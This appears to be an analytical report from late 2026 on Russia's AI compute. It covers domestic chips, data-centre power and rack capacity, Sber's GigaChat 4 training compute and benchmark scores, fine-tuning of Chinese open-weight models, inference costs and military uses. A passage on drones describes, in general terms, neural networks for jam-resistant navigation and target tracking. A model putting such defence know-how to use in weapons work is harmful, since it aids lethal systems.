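Many AI jobs don't require a large model, which supports the case for a domestic chip industry. A camera that reads number plates or a machine that spots faulty parts needs a small network, little memory and no fast connection to other chips. Business demand is also becoming more favourable to domestic chips. CNews' research arm interviewed large customers and suppliers between July and September 2026 and found that most customers wanted balanced systems for inference, not the biggest GPU clusters. But their uses included AI agents and searching company documents with a language model, which generally need far more memory than Russian accelerators have.

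Security is the strongest reason to accept a slower chip. A ministry or nuclear operator may prefer a processor whose design it can inspect over an Nvidia chip whose design it can't. According to electronics.ru, the state nuclear company Rosatom has described AI in critical infrastructure as its next challenge. A Russian design made in China or Taiwan would only partly protect Rosatom, because the factory could still alter the chip or stop supplying it.

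The case for using domestic chips in drones is weaker for now. Russian arms makers can still get Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, and a 90 nm chip of comparable speed would be too large and hot for a small drone. Domestic chips could do simpler jobs, such as processing radar or radio signals, and would become more attractive if the supply of Jetsons stopped.

The money would buy much more capacity for training large models if spent on imports. Sber's planned 250 billion roubles, about $2.8 billion at the same exchange rate, would pay for more than 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips at their September price. Huawei is very unlikely to sell Sber that many, but even a twentieth of them would provide several times the AI compute of all the Russian machines with known chips. The same sum spent on Russian factories would not produce any comparable accelerators this decade.

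## Can Russia house and power more AI data centres?

Russia could house and power several times as many AI chips as it has. A cluster of 10,000 new Nvidia accelerators needs about 22 to 30 megawatts, including cooling, which is less than 2% of the country's data centre capacity. Finding that much power in one place near Moscow can take years, and expensive loans have slowed construction. But these problems mostly hold back ordinary cloud and hosting companies, because AI developers can't get enough chips to fill a large new site.

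### Racks and megawatts

Operators measure capacity in racks (the cabinets that hold servers) or in megawatts. The research firm iKS-Consulting counted 85,800 racks in Russia's commercial data centres at the end of 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Russian data centre racks set to increase over 9% in 2026* (2026). Operators added only 4,600 that year, and iKS-Consulting expected about 8,000 more in 2026.

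NF Group counts 1.8 gigawatts, about twice the total five years earlier. This count also covers corporate and state sites. Коммерсантъ reports that NF Group thinks the market could reach 3 to 3.5 gigawatts by 2030–31 if operators can get the electricity.

Computer Weekly's *In conflict* cites a figure of 2.6 gigawatts for April 2024 from the newspaper Vedomosti. Like the higher totals of 3.6 and 5.4 gigawatts, this figure probably includes cryptocurrency mines, since NF Group found much less capacity nearly two years later. Ordinary data centres have grown by less than 0.2 gigawatts a year, so mining must account for most of the recent growth in the higher totals.

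About 75% of commercial capacity is in the Moscow region and another 8–10% is in St Petersburg, according to NF Group's figures in Коммерсантъ. Moscow's data centres were about 95% full in early 2026, with at most 1,400 free racks, www1.ru (2026) reported. Rents have risen as a result. An average rack in Moscow cost 170,800 roubles in the second quarter of 2026, 15.7% more than a year earlier, according to CNews' *Цена стойки в российских ЦОДах резко пошла вверх. Рост достигает 30%* (2026). This is evidently a monthly price, since operators' revenue for 2024, which IXcellerate's *Russian data center market* puts at 130.9 billion roubles, works out to about 134,000 roubles per rack per month.

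No published figure seems to exist for the share of Russian racks that can take AI servers, but it is probably small. A standard commercial rack supplies about 5 kilowatts. One server with eight H100s uses up to 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B300s uses about 14. Nvidia's densest systems put 72 chips in one rack, which draws more than 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Denis Khleborodov, who runs the cloud provider Cloud X, wrote in CNews in July that the scarce resources are now electricity and the ability to handle dense loads, rather than floor space.

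An ordinary data centre can run an AI server if the neighbouring racks are left empty and the server uses their share of the power. Moscow's 1,400 free racks could run about 500 B300 servers this way, with about 4,000 chips in total. However, the free racks are scattered over many buildings, so the chips would be useful for inference but not for training one large model.

### Plenty of electricity, few connections

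Russia's main grid has about 260 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than a hundred times what the country's ordinary data centres can use. But Russia is short of substations and power lines with room for a large new customer, and the shortage is worst around Moscow.

Kirill Solyev of Softline, an IT group, told Computer Weekly in 2025 that Moscow had about 50 megawatts left and that finding a site for a 60-megawatt data centre could take up to three years. He expected the southern part of the Moscow region to be 564 megawatts short by 2030. NF Group estimates the region's current shortage at 200 to 300 megawatts. Companies are building or designing projects there with about the same total capacity, but some may never open.

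Moscow's power shortage will ease slowly. According to www1.ru, new power stations for the city are due in 2027–2030 and new high-voltage lines in 2030–2032. Nikita Tsaplin, the head of the hosting company RUVDS, wrote in ComNews in July that grid companies had already begun refusing to connect new data centres in the city. Data centres also compete with housing, offices and warehouses for the remaining grid connections. Kommersant reports that a hectare of land in or near Moscow with 10 megawatts attached costs 0.8 to 1 billion roubles, or about $10–12 million at October's exchange rate of 82 roubles to the dollar.

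Estimates of unmet demand vary by source. Tsaplin puts the shortage at 30,000 to 40,000 racks, which at 5 kilowatts each is 150 to 200 megawatts and fits the other figures. Key Point, a data-centre company that would benefit if investors believed its estimate, says Russia needs 30,000 new racks a year for five years, which would nearly triple the commercial market.

A company could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. The power company T Plus has proposed building data centres next to its heat and power plants. New gas turbines are hard to get. Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund, said in November that buyers worldwide wait four to five years for one, according to РБК. Russian buyers also cannot buy from the leading Western makers.

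The other option is to build far from Moscow. Operators have opened sites in Yekaterinburg and Kazan, but demand there is low. Ilya Mikhailov, who runs Selectel's data centres, told www1.ru that regional sites can be unprofitable for large operators because their customers are in the capital. AI computing depends much less on being close to its users.

### Powering 10,000 accelerators

Ten thousand accelerators fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. If the chips are B300s, the servers use about 17.5 megawatts. Networking and storage add roughly a tenth, bringing the total to about 19 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads depend on the building, so the table uses both the 15% that Yandex reports for its newer sites and the world average of 55%. The power figure for Huawei's chips is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that a 384-chip CloudMatrix system draws about 560 kilowatts.

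| 10,000 chips | H100-equivalents | Computing (MW) | Total, efficient site (MW) | Total, average site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 14 | 16 | 21 |
| Nvidia B300 | 23,000 | 19 | 22 | 30 |
| Huawei 910C | 7,900 | 15 | 17 | 23 |

Epoch AI's data on Colossus 2 lead to a similar estimate. That site uses 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 10,000 B300s would use 19 megawatts.

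The B300s would more than triple Russia's AI compute if the country had 10,000 H100-equivalents before the drone strikes. Even at an average site, they would use about three-fifths of the power Solyev thought was free in Moscow, and less than the 49-megawatt grid connection that Yandex's Kaluga data centre had in 2024. Russia therefore has enough electricity for one cluster of this size, and the difficulty would be finding a suitable building. Ten such clusters would need 220 to 300 megawatts, as much as all the data centres that companies are building or designing around Moscow.

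Sber wants a data centre on that larger scale. German Gref has said the bank needs at least 200 megawatts and ideally 300 to 400, according to Computer Weekly. Much of that capacity would serve ordinary banking and cloud customers. If Sber used 200 megawatts only for AI, it could run about 67,000 B300s at an average site. Servers for that many chips would cost more than $8 billion at the $1 million each that Selectel's chief executive quoted. Sber planned to invest 350 billion roubles (about $4.3 billion) in AI by 2026, according to Chugueva and Zhang (2026), in *Customer-oriented approach vital in AI-driven economy, says Sberbank CFO*.

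### What the state has planned

On 24 November 2026 Putin told the government to approve, by the end of the year, a programme for building data centres in coal-mining regions, above all Kuzbass in southern Siberia and Yakutia in the far northeast (Ведомости). These regions have fuel, cold air and a coal industry that needs customers. Kuzbass is also more than 3,000 kilometres from Ukraine, which is probably why CNews called the planned sites "doomsday data centres". Reports of the order do not mention a budget or a target in megawatts.

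The same instructions also tell the government to introduce a more modest measure that could help sooner, a "take or pay" rule for electricity transmission. Customers would pay for the grid capacity they reserve even if they do not use it, so companies that hold more than they need would have a reason to give some up. This could free connections near Moscow without new power lines, though how much capacity it would free depends on the price and on which customers the government exempts.

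Two days later, at Sber's AI Journey conference, Putin called for more data centres, a modernised grid and both large and small nuclear plants to supply AI, according to Коммерсантъ. He also proposed public-private partnerships to speed up construction (РИА Новости). In an earlier speech reported by NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, he had listed data centres and "computing power with stable energy supply" among the things Russia needs for its own AI.

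In the late 2010s, Rosatom opened a data centre with a design capacity of 48 megawatts beside its Kalinin nuclear plant, northwest of Moscow. A site like that gets steady power and avoids the crowded Moscow grid. New reactors will take much longer to help. Rosatom's first small nuclear plant on land, in northern Yakutia, will have 55-megawatt reactors, each able to power about 20,000 B300s. But the company has aimed to start the first reactor in 2028, and it intends the plant mainly to supply local mines.

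Two other plans are at an early stage. CNews reported in September that officials in several federal districts were working on clusters of data centres. Each cluster would serve several regions, and its data centres would share expensive infrastructure. AK&M's *Vladimir Putin instructed the Cabinet of Ministers to consider the creation* (2025) reports a December 2025 order to consider a national supercomputing centre. No decision to build the centre seems to have been made public.

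In an interview for *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025), Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin estimated that Russia's whole power sector needs 40 trillion roubles ($506 billion) for generation over the next 16 years, and another 5 trillion for grids. The 40 trillion is the largest sum in this debate and is easy to misread as a budget for AI, but homes, factories and railways would use most of the electricity. Vedyakhin was probably quoting the government's long-term power plan, which runs to 2042, about when his 16-year period ends.

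In the same interview, Vedyakhin warned that the energy AI consumes makes returns on investment "either very distant or not visible at all".

### What companies are building, and how they pay for it

Russian companies were building 42 data centres in June 2026, at a cost of 282.1 billion roubles, according to a count by Techexpo and the investment analysts PKR, which ServerNews reported, citing Forbes. Yandex, Sber, VKontakte, the data-centre company DataPro and the conglomerate Sistema are among those building the largest.

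| Techexpo and PKR's count, June 2026 | Projects | Cost (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in the previous three years | 128 | about 1,000 |
| Under construction | 42 | 282.1 |
| Suspended | 38 | 128.6 |
| Due to open by 2030 | 97 | 838.1 |

Owners have suspended nearly a third of the announced projects, but these made up only about an eighth of the money, so the large projects have mostly survived. The number of projects in active construction still fell by 41.6% between May 2023 and May 2026.

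Data centres abroad often cost about $10 million per megawatt, excluding servers. At that price, the projects under construction would add around 340 megawatts. Those due by 2030 would add about 1,000, somewhat less than NF Group forecasts for the same period. Russian costs may be quite different, but the estimate suggests that the forecast depends on projects nobody has announced yet.

The largest projects still to come include Sber's sites in the Moscow and Saratov regions, the aluminium producer Rusal's site in Irkutsk, and new phases of DataPro's Moscow campus. The Saratov region's large nuclear plant may have attracted Sber, though both of the bank's sites are well within range of Ukrainian drones.

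Some of the suspensions had little to do with sanctions or electricity. Alcon Group stopped work on projects worth 10 billion roubles after a fire. Wildberries and Rosenergoatom, a Rosatom subsidiary, each halted a data centre over legal and land problems.

High interest rates have done wider damage. iKS-Consulting blamed the central bank's key rate for the unusually weak growth of 2025. A data centre can take ten years to pay for itself, and one that does earns roughly 10% of its cost each year. The property consultancy CORE.XP expected the key rate to fall to 12% during 2026, and companies normally borrow at more than the key rate. If such a data centre were built entirely with borrowed money, the interest would exceed its income unless rents kept rising as fast as they did this year.

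High interest rates hurt independent operators most because they build with borrowed money and need tenants, whereas Sber can pay from its profits. In November Gref told investors that the bank might buy data-centre companies (Interfax), although the Siberian news agency SIA reported that it will spend most of the money on building its own capacity faster. Large companies are also buying land, power connections and equipment from troubled projects. Just before the drone strikes, Kommersant reported that property developers were entering the market too. As a result, a few rich owners will probably control more of the sites suitable for AI.

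New design rules have added paperwork since March 2025. Tsaplin, a hosting provider, told Computer Weekly that they could increase the time it takes to build a data centre from about five years to seven. His business gives him a reason to complain about regulation, and a company in a hurry can build faster than that.

### Cooling, backup power and worn-out equipment

Engineering systems such as cooling, power supply and backup generators make up about 75% of the cost of a Russian data centre, and general construction only 15%, according to Коммерсантъ. By some estimates, foreign currency accounts for about 40% of a project's cost. Construction has become 2 to 2.5 times as expensive, partly because of sanctions.

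Western companies used to supply much of this equipment. Several left in 2022, and the French firm Schneider Electric sold its Russian business to local managers. Chinese and Russian manufacturers now offer replacements for most of the equipment. Ruslan Akhmedshin of DKS, a Russian manufacturer of electrical equipment, argued in ComNews that producing these systems in Russia has become a strategic question, though his company has a commercial interest in that view. Liquid cooling for dense AI racks is newer, and few Russian engineers have experience with it.

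Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claims in *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (April 2026) that 10-to-15-year-old batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems are already failing on a large scale in Russian data centres. Citing unnamed "market participants", the service says about 20% of commercial data centres are affected. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the service has an interest in making Russia look weak.

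Lead-acid backup batteries usually last five to ten years, so many of those that operators bought before the invasion are now due for replacement. The Russian operator 3data expects companies to spend the next three to five years modernising old sites as well as opening new ones, though it cites heavier loads rather than ageing batteries as the reason.

But "affected" could mean anything from a dead battery to a closed building, and no Russian industry data seem to confirm the 20%. The service writes that failures rose in small commercial data centres and companies' own server rooms. Large AI clusters are mostly in newer buildings, and batteries are among the easiest parts to buy from China. The claim therefore seems to apply mainly to old, small sites whose owners have put off repairs.

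### Chips still run out first

Russia's recent chip imports would hardly fill one small data centre. Kodik's "dozens" of GPU servers in 2026 is vague, but it could mean 50, which would need about 1 megawatt. The 1,111 servers that Shreya sent from India in 2024 need 14 to 19 megawatts. Russia seems to have found room for them, as there were no reports of H100s being stored for lack of power. A full year of imports at that rate would have needed 34 to 45 megawatts, which would be difficult to supply in Moscow but manageable nationally.

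Buildings and grid connections, rather than chips, would limit Russian AI for some time if Russian companies could suddenly buy chips by the hundred thousand, whether because the sanctions ended or because Beijing let Huawei sell freely. Servers can arrive within months, while a large new site with its own power lines takes years. Some American companies already face this limit. Drone strikes could have a similar effect even if the chip supply didn't change, since the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit had about a third as much capacity as all the projects under construction will probably add.

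Cryptocurrency mines could ease such a shortage. They have perhaps 3.6 gigawatts of connected power, based on subtracting NF Group's total from the grid operator's, and 1% of that would run 10,000 B300s. Most mines lack the cooling, backup power and fast fibre links of a data centre, but American mining companies have converted their sites for AI. AI training also tolerates power cuts better than banking does, because it can restart from a saved copy.

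## What models can Russia train and run on the compute it has?

Russia has enough chips to train large models of its own, but not enough to keep up with frontier developers. The main training run for Sber's newest model, GigaChat 4, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computation that 9,000 H100s could complete in 16 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the same chips for 11 months. Many other Russian developers save compute by starting from Chinese open-weight models. Running models for millions of users could soon require more chips than training them.

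### GigaChat 4

Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 at its AI Journey conference, along with a smaller model, GigaChat 4 37B, and new image and video generators, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Sber says GigaChat 4 can plan a task, use tools such as search and code, check its own results and keep working for several hours (CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026)). Anyone may download the weights and use them commercially, though American companies would first have to consider the sanctions on Sber.

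Sber's model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token. Most sit in groups called experts. Each layer that contains experts has 256 of them, and for every token the model picks eight and adds one that it always uses (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*).

GigaChat 4 can take in just over a million tokens at once, four times as many as its predecessor. Ordinary attention scores every pair of tokens, which for a text that long would mean a trillion scores in each attention matrix. According to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026), 48 of the model's attention layers save compute by keeping a running summary of fixed size. The other 16 use a DeepSeek technique that attends only to the most relevant earlier passages.

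The scores in the table come from Sber's technical report, as cited by Antipov and Faisal. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, DeepSWE tests longer programming tasks, Terminal-Bench tests work in a command line, and HLE consists of very hard academic questions.

| Test (% correct) | GigaChat 4 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
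| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | 64.7 | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.3 | 30.3 | 61.8 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
| DeepSWE | 35.4 | – | 74.3 | – | – |
| HLE | 23.9 | – | 43.4 | – | – |

Antipov writes only "DeepSeek 4.1" for two of these results, but he probably means the Flash version that Faisal names. Flash is DeepSeek's smaller line, and its V4 version had 284 billion parameters. Sber's flagship may therefore be losing two of the three direct comparisons to a model less than half its size.

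The gap between GigaChat 4's results on the two software tests is also a bad sign. SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024 and its correct fixes are public, so developers can easily train for it, deliberately or not. GigaChat 4 scores less than half as much as DeepSeek's model on DeepSWE, which is probably a better guide to how it would handle a long, unfamiliar job.

The program that runs a test can change the result a lot. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model card for Sber's previous flagship, reports 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench. The new report gives 64.7% and 30.3% for the same model, perhaps because Sber used a different agent program or the later version with reasoning. Some of the apparent progress between releases could have similar causes.

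Faisal notes that Sber compared GigaChat 4 with four open-weight models but left out the strongest ones, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. Sber also left out closed models, whose weights are not public. Older results from American companies give a rough idea of how far behind them GigaChat 4 is. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On HLE, GPT-5 reached about 25% without tools in August 2025. GigaChat 4 is therefore about 9 to 15 months behind the American companies on these tests, and probably further behind on long tasks.

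In December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where users vote on answers, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* (2025). In September 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT presented a reasoning version of GigaChat 3.5 as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini (Dexter, *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, 2026). Both foreign models were well over a year old by then.

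### How long the training run takes

Sber raised its target for pretraining, the long first stage of training, on general text, from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, Antipov reports. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, that comes to 6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about one and a half times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 in 2024, a quarter of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 and a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

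The next table shows how long such a run would take at 40% utilisation. Sber has reportedly bought the 9,000 chips since 2022, but their type is not public.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Yandex's Chervonenkis (1,592 A100s) | 9,000 A100s | 9,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 × 10²⁴ (GigaChat 4) | 9 months | 51 days | 16 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1.6 years | 103 days | 33 days |
| 10²⁶ | 16 years | 2.8 years | 11 months |

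At least some of Sber's chips are probably H100s. Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 in 8-bit numbers at every stage, and the H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 lacks. The GigaChat team also listed 32 H100s as the hardware for one of its entries on MERA, a Russian benchmark for language models. If Sber trained GigaChat 4 in 8-bit numbers too, the run could have taken somewhat less time than the table shows.

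GigaChat 4 is also fairly good evidence that Sber has far more compute than its two machines on the Top500. Those machines would have taken about a year for this run alone, and neither has chips suited to 8-bit training. Sber also developed GigaChat 3.5 in the same year. To finish GigaChat 4's pretraining in six months, Sber would have needed nearly 800 H100s working on nothing else. To finish in two months, it would have needed about 2,400. This makes the figure of 9,000 more believable but doesn't confirm it.

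The times in the table cover only a single successful run. Before a large run, developers train many small models to find out which design and data mix work best. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 had gone into experiments rather than the final training of released models. Sber also had to invent ways to keep its new attention layers stable in training, according to its GigaChat 3.5 model card. Such work usually involves failed runs.

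Sber also makes some of its own training data. GigaChat 3's training text included about 5.5 trillion tokens generated by AI models, according to *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*, another Sber model card. Generating them all with a model with 36 billion active parameters would have taken about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the compute for GigaChat 4's pretraining. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so at 15% utilisation this would have taken about a fifth as much chip time as the pretraining, and more if Sber discarded a lot of the text.

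Reinforcement learning could be the biggest omission. A model that learns to carry out long tasks has to attempt them thousands of times, and each attempt can take many thousands of tokens. xAI indicated that it used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. If Sber did the same, its total for GigaChat 4 would double to about 10²⁵ FLOP, not counting experiments.

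In total, Sber could plausibly have used two to four times the compute of the pretraining run, or 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take one to two months on 9,000 H100s, or three to seven months on 9,000 A100s. Sber could therefore produce a model of this size once or twice a year and still have chips left for its customers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is possible only in theory, because it would leave Sber with no chips for anything else.

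### Starting from someone else's model

A company can avoid most of the computation needed to train a model by starting from an open-weight one, as T-Bank did with T-pro 1.0, released in December 2024. According to its model card, T-Bank took a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 32 billion parameters, published by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on another 140 billion tokens, including a lot of Russian text. This takes about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, or eight days on 100 H100s. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen 2.5 on as many as 18 trillion tokens, so T-Bank did less than 1% of the total computation.

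Yandex used the same shortcut for YandexGPT 5 Pro, which it announced in February 2025 and trained starting from Qwen 2.5's weights. Training a model of that size from scratch on that much text would have taken Chervonenkis almost seven months. Yandex did train the smaller YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. That run would take Chervonenkis about six weeks. MTS published Cotype Nano, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that uses Qwen's architecture and seems to have started from its weights.

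Some of the further training reduces the computation foreign models need for Russian text. A model designed mainly for English and Chinese splits Russian words into many small tokens, and each token takes computation to process. Developers can replace the token list with one that has more Russian word parts, then train the model to use it. Researchers at Moscow State University did this with Qwen 2.5 to create RuadaptQwen.

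Few Russian developers train large models from scratch. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber researchers, reports that few foundation models existed for Russian, mainly because of the compute required. The three other Russian-language models it names, T-pro, RuadaptQwen and Zero-Mistral, all started from the weights of Chinese or French models.

Russian developers disagree about whether such a model counts as Russian. Sber takes the strict view and stresses that it trains its flagship models from scratch. On ai-sage, the account where it publishes its models, Sber described GigaChat 3 as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained on its own texts. It said version 3.1 was "not a DeepSeek fine-tune", according to AI-Radar's *GigaChat rilascia modelli open source*.

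Sber appears to have trained GigaChat 4 itself rather than starting from DeepSeek V3's weights. GigaChat 4's mix of layers differs from V3's, so Sber could not simply have loaded the Chinese weights and continued training. Sber also published snapshots from the middle of training in which outsiders can see the model improve, which would be hard to fake. The suspicion of copying is understandable because GigaChat 4 has the same number of experts per layer as V3 and uses one of DeepSeek's attention methods, but copying a published design is normal and different from copying the weights.

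The looser view is that control matters more than origin. At AI Journey, Vladimir Putin warned against a situation in which foreigners press a button and everything stops working, and said Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its sovereign models (Коммерсантъ). He also complained that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. Alibaba cannot switch off a Qwen model that runs on a Russian server. T-Bank can change how the model answers, but it can't inspect the 18 trillion tokens used to train it or rule out hidden behaviour.

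A bigger practical weakness is that Alibaba and DeepSeek have not promised Russia that they will keep publishing their models' weights. If they stopped, Russian developers could keep using the old models but would fall further behind each year. Sber could still train new models.

The label could also be worth money. If the state bought only models trained from scratch in Russia, Sber would have very few competitors, because a training run like GigaChat 4's needs chips that hardly anyone else in the country has. Under the looser definition, a bank or university with a hundred H100s could compete.

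### Running the models for users

One copy of GigaChat 4 stored in 8-bit numbers takes up about 708 gigabytes, and Sber describes running it on two servers with eight H100s each. The full 16-bit version takes four such servers. If Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs were all H100s and did nothing else, they could hold about 560 copies of the 8-bit version.

Sber doesn't seem to have published how many people use GigaChat 4 or how much text they process with it. Serving ten million users who each process 10,000 tokens a day would take about 640 H100s at 15% utilisation. Sber could manage that, but probably no other Russian company could.

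Agents need much more computing power than chat. In a job lasting several hours, an agent can easily process 2 million tokens as it reads files, writes code and corrects mistakes. If one million of those ten million users gave GigaChat 4 one such job a day, the service would need about 12,800 more H100s, which is probably more than Russia has. Reusing earlier calculations can reduce this somewhat, but Sber would still struggle to offer agents, GigaChat 4's main new feature, to everyone. A service for 50,000 programmers would need about 640 H100s, which is realistic.

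There seem to be no reports of Sber limiting access to the new model, though it had been out for only nine days by 5 December. Russia was already short of chips for inference before the release. One source told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that the country had "a big lack of GPUs", too few even for current needs. The newspaper also calculated from UN trade data that Russian imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The real fall was probably smaller, because thousands of H100s arrived from India that year inside finished servers, which may not appear as chips in trade data.

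High prices restrict the use of large models even without formal limits. The cloud company immers.cloud charges $43.55 an hour, or about $32,000 a month, for the eight H200s it recommends for Sber's earlier 702-billion-parameter model (immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-702B-A36B*). A version with 10 billion parameters runs on one older Nvidia A10 card for $0.53 an hour (immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B*). Few businesses would pay 82 times as much to sort customer complaints or search a company handbook.

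Sber intends its 37-billion-parameter GigaChat 4 for running agents on limited hardware, according to *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* (Сергеева, 2026). About 4 billion of its parameters are active, so each token takes a tenth of the arithmetic, and one H100 can hold the whole model. On the same assumptions, ten million chat users would need only about 60 H100s.

Companies can use Sber's flagship model for free, but Faisal notes that the free licence for the smaller model covers only individuals and non-commercial use. Few companies can afford to run the flagship, so Sber presumably hopes to charge for the smaller model, which many can afford to run.

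### Military uses

A drone that recognises a tank needs almost no central compute. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military*, from 2025, argues that Russia has prioritised military uses of AI, partly because many of them work without huge clusters. Its main example is navigation. When Ukrainian jamming blocks satellite signals or replaces them with false ones, a Russian Geran-2 attack drone falls back on gyroscopes and accelerometers. A processor calculates the drone's position from the turns and changes of speed they measure, but small errors add up and the drone gradually drifts off course.

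A small neural network can correct the drift by comparing camera images of the ground with stored images to locate the drone, without any radio signal. A similar network can keep a drone aimed at its target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Most drones at the front did not yet use AI models when T-invariant wrote, but Ukraine has since found Nvidia modules in several Russian weapons.

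Training also takes little compute. The image-recognition network ResNet-50 needs about 8 billion operations per picture. Training it on 1.3 million pictures, each shown 90 times, takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single A100 can do in about six hours. GigaChat 4's pretraining took more than a million times as much compute. Moscow State University's MSU-270 could train thousands of such networks a month, even on the lowest estimate of its size. T-invariant reports that Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter and the head of the university's AI institute, named drones and the oil and gas industry as priorities.

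For these weapons, sanctions matter more for the chip each drone needs than for data-center GPUs. T-invariant describes advanced drone chips as expensive and hard to buy in steady quantities. A factory that receives a different batch each month has to keep adapting its design, which slows mass production more than a shortage of H100s would.

The armed forces may still benefit from the large civilian models. The head of the Defence Ministry's AI department has said that technology passes both ways between the military and civilian sectors, according to *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a study by the British defence think tank RUSI. On 30 November Sber announced GigaCode Agentic, a model it had trained further to find security flaws in software (CNews), which can help people either repair their own systems or break into others. An intelligence service would need only a few servers to run such a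 model, and it could also use a Chinese open-weight one.

### Is compute what holds Russia back?

In late May 2026, Putin said that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models for sensitive areas such as government and defence, Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported. GigaChat 4 does show that a Russian company can train a large and useful model with no foreign help except the chips. But the count of three is wrong, because France's Mistral also develops its own models. In Sber's tests, Mistral Large 4 beat GigaChat 4 on Terminal-Bench by more than six points.

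Ruslan Yunusov of the Russian Quantum Center had similarly told Putin in 2024 that Russia was one of three countries with a full range of IT capabilities. T-invariant objected that a country that can't make advanced processors doesn't have the full range, a standard that Russia and almost every other country fail to meet.

Putin's assessment of AI has varied. He once said that a country with a monopoly on AI would rule the world. On 19 November he said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to the state broadcaster RT. A week later he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work together (РБК). This last position suits Russia, which has good drones but few H100s.

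Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber argues that model size matters less than it used to. In June he told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya that models had reached "a saturation point" in parameter count and that the next step was to compress them. He said a credit-scoring model doesn't need to handle rare dialects or quote poetry. Sber's releases only partly support his argument.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billion) | Active (billion) | Pretraining (FLOP) |
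|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra (preview) | November 2025 | 702 | 36 | not public |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 2026 | 432 | 28 | about 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 | 41 | about 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

The date of the GigaChat 3 preview comes from ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025), and the estimate for GigaChat 3.5 assumes that Antipov's 11 trillion tokens refer to it. GigaChat 3.5 was about 40% smaller than the model it replaced and did better on most of Sber's tests, as Vedyakhin would expect. But less than six months after the interview, Sber released a flagship that had more parameters, used more training data and took about 2.7 times as much compute to pretrain.

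Vedyakhin is right about most everyday uses, where a small model is good enough and far cheaper. Developers still need large clusters, though, because they often make good small models by training them on the output of large ones. Vedyakhin also has products to sell, and in the same interview he offered Russian models to developing countries, admitting that they would at first be slower and "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek".

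Kiselev, an economist writing for Carnegie in July 2026, mostly blames Russian institutions. He cites the historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016 that the country wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without the secure property rights, independent courts and political competition that help inventors turn ideas into businesses. Kiselev also notes that Russia's research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010, and that former employees of Tinkoff and Yandex have built their most successful companies abroad.

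The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev told The Times that Russia lacks the investment climate and independent start-ups that AI needs, and about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, left the country in 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Putin's Tech Paranoia Is Dragging Russia Into the Past*. Developers also face political pressure, according to RFE/RL (2025). When Yandex's assistant Alice refused to answer a question about monuments to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War, former president Dmitry Medvedev called its creator "a terrible coward" and hinted at punishing the company's managers. Developers therefore spend effort keeping their models away from politics.

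The best evidence for Kiselev's view comes from the years before the invasion. Russian companies could then buy any chips they could pay for, as T-invariant notes, and Sber could rent extra capacity from Microsoft. Yet the five Russian machines on the Top500 had a total of 4,568 A100s, while High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund that later founded DeepSeek, had about 10,000 in 2021. Sanctions cannot explain that difference. Russian companies had less money, had a smaller market, and saw less reason to gamble on very large models.

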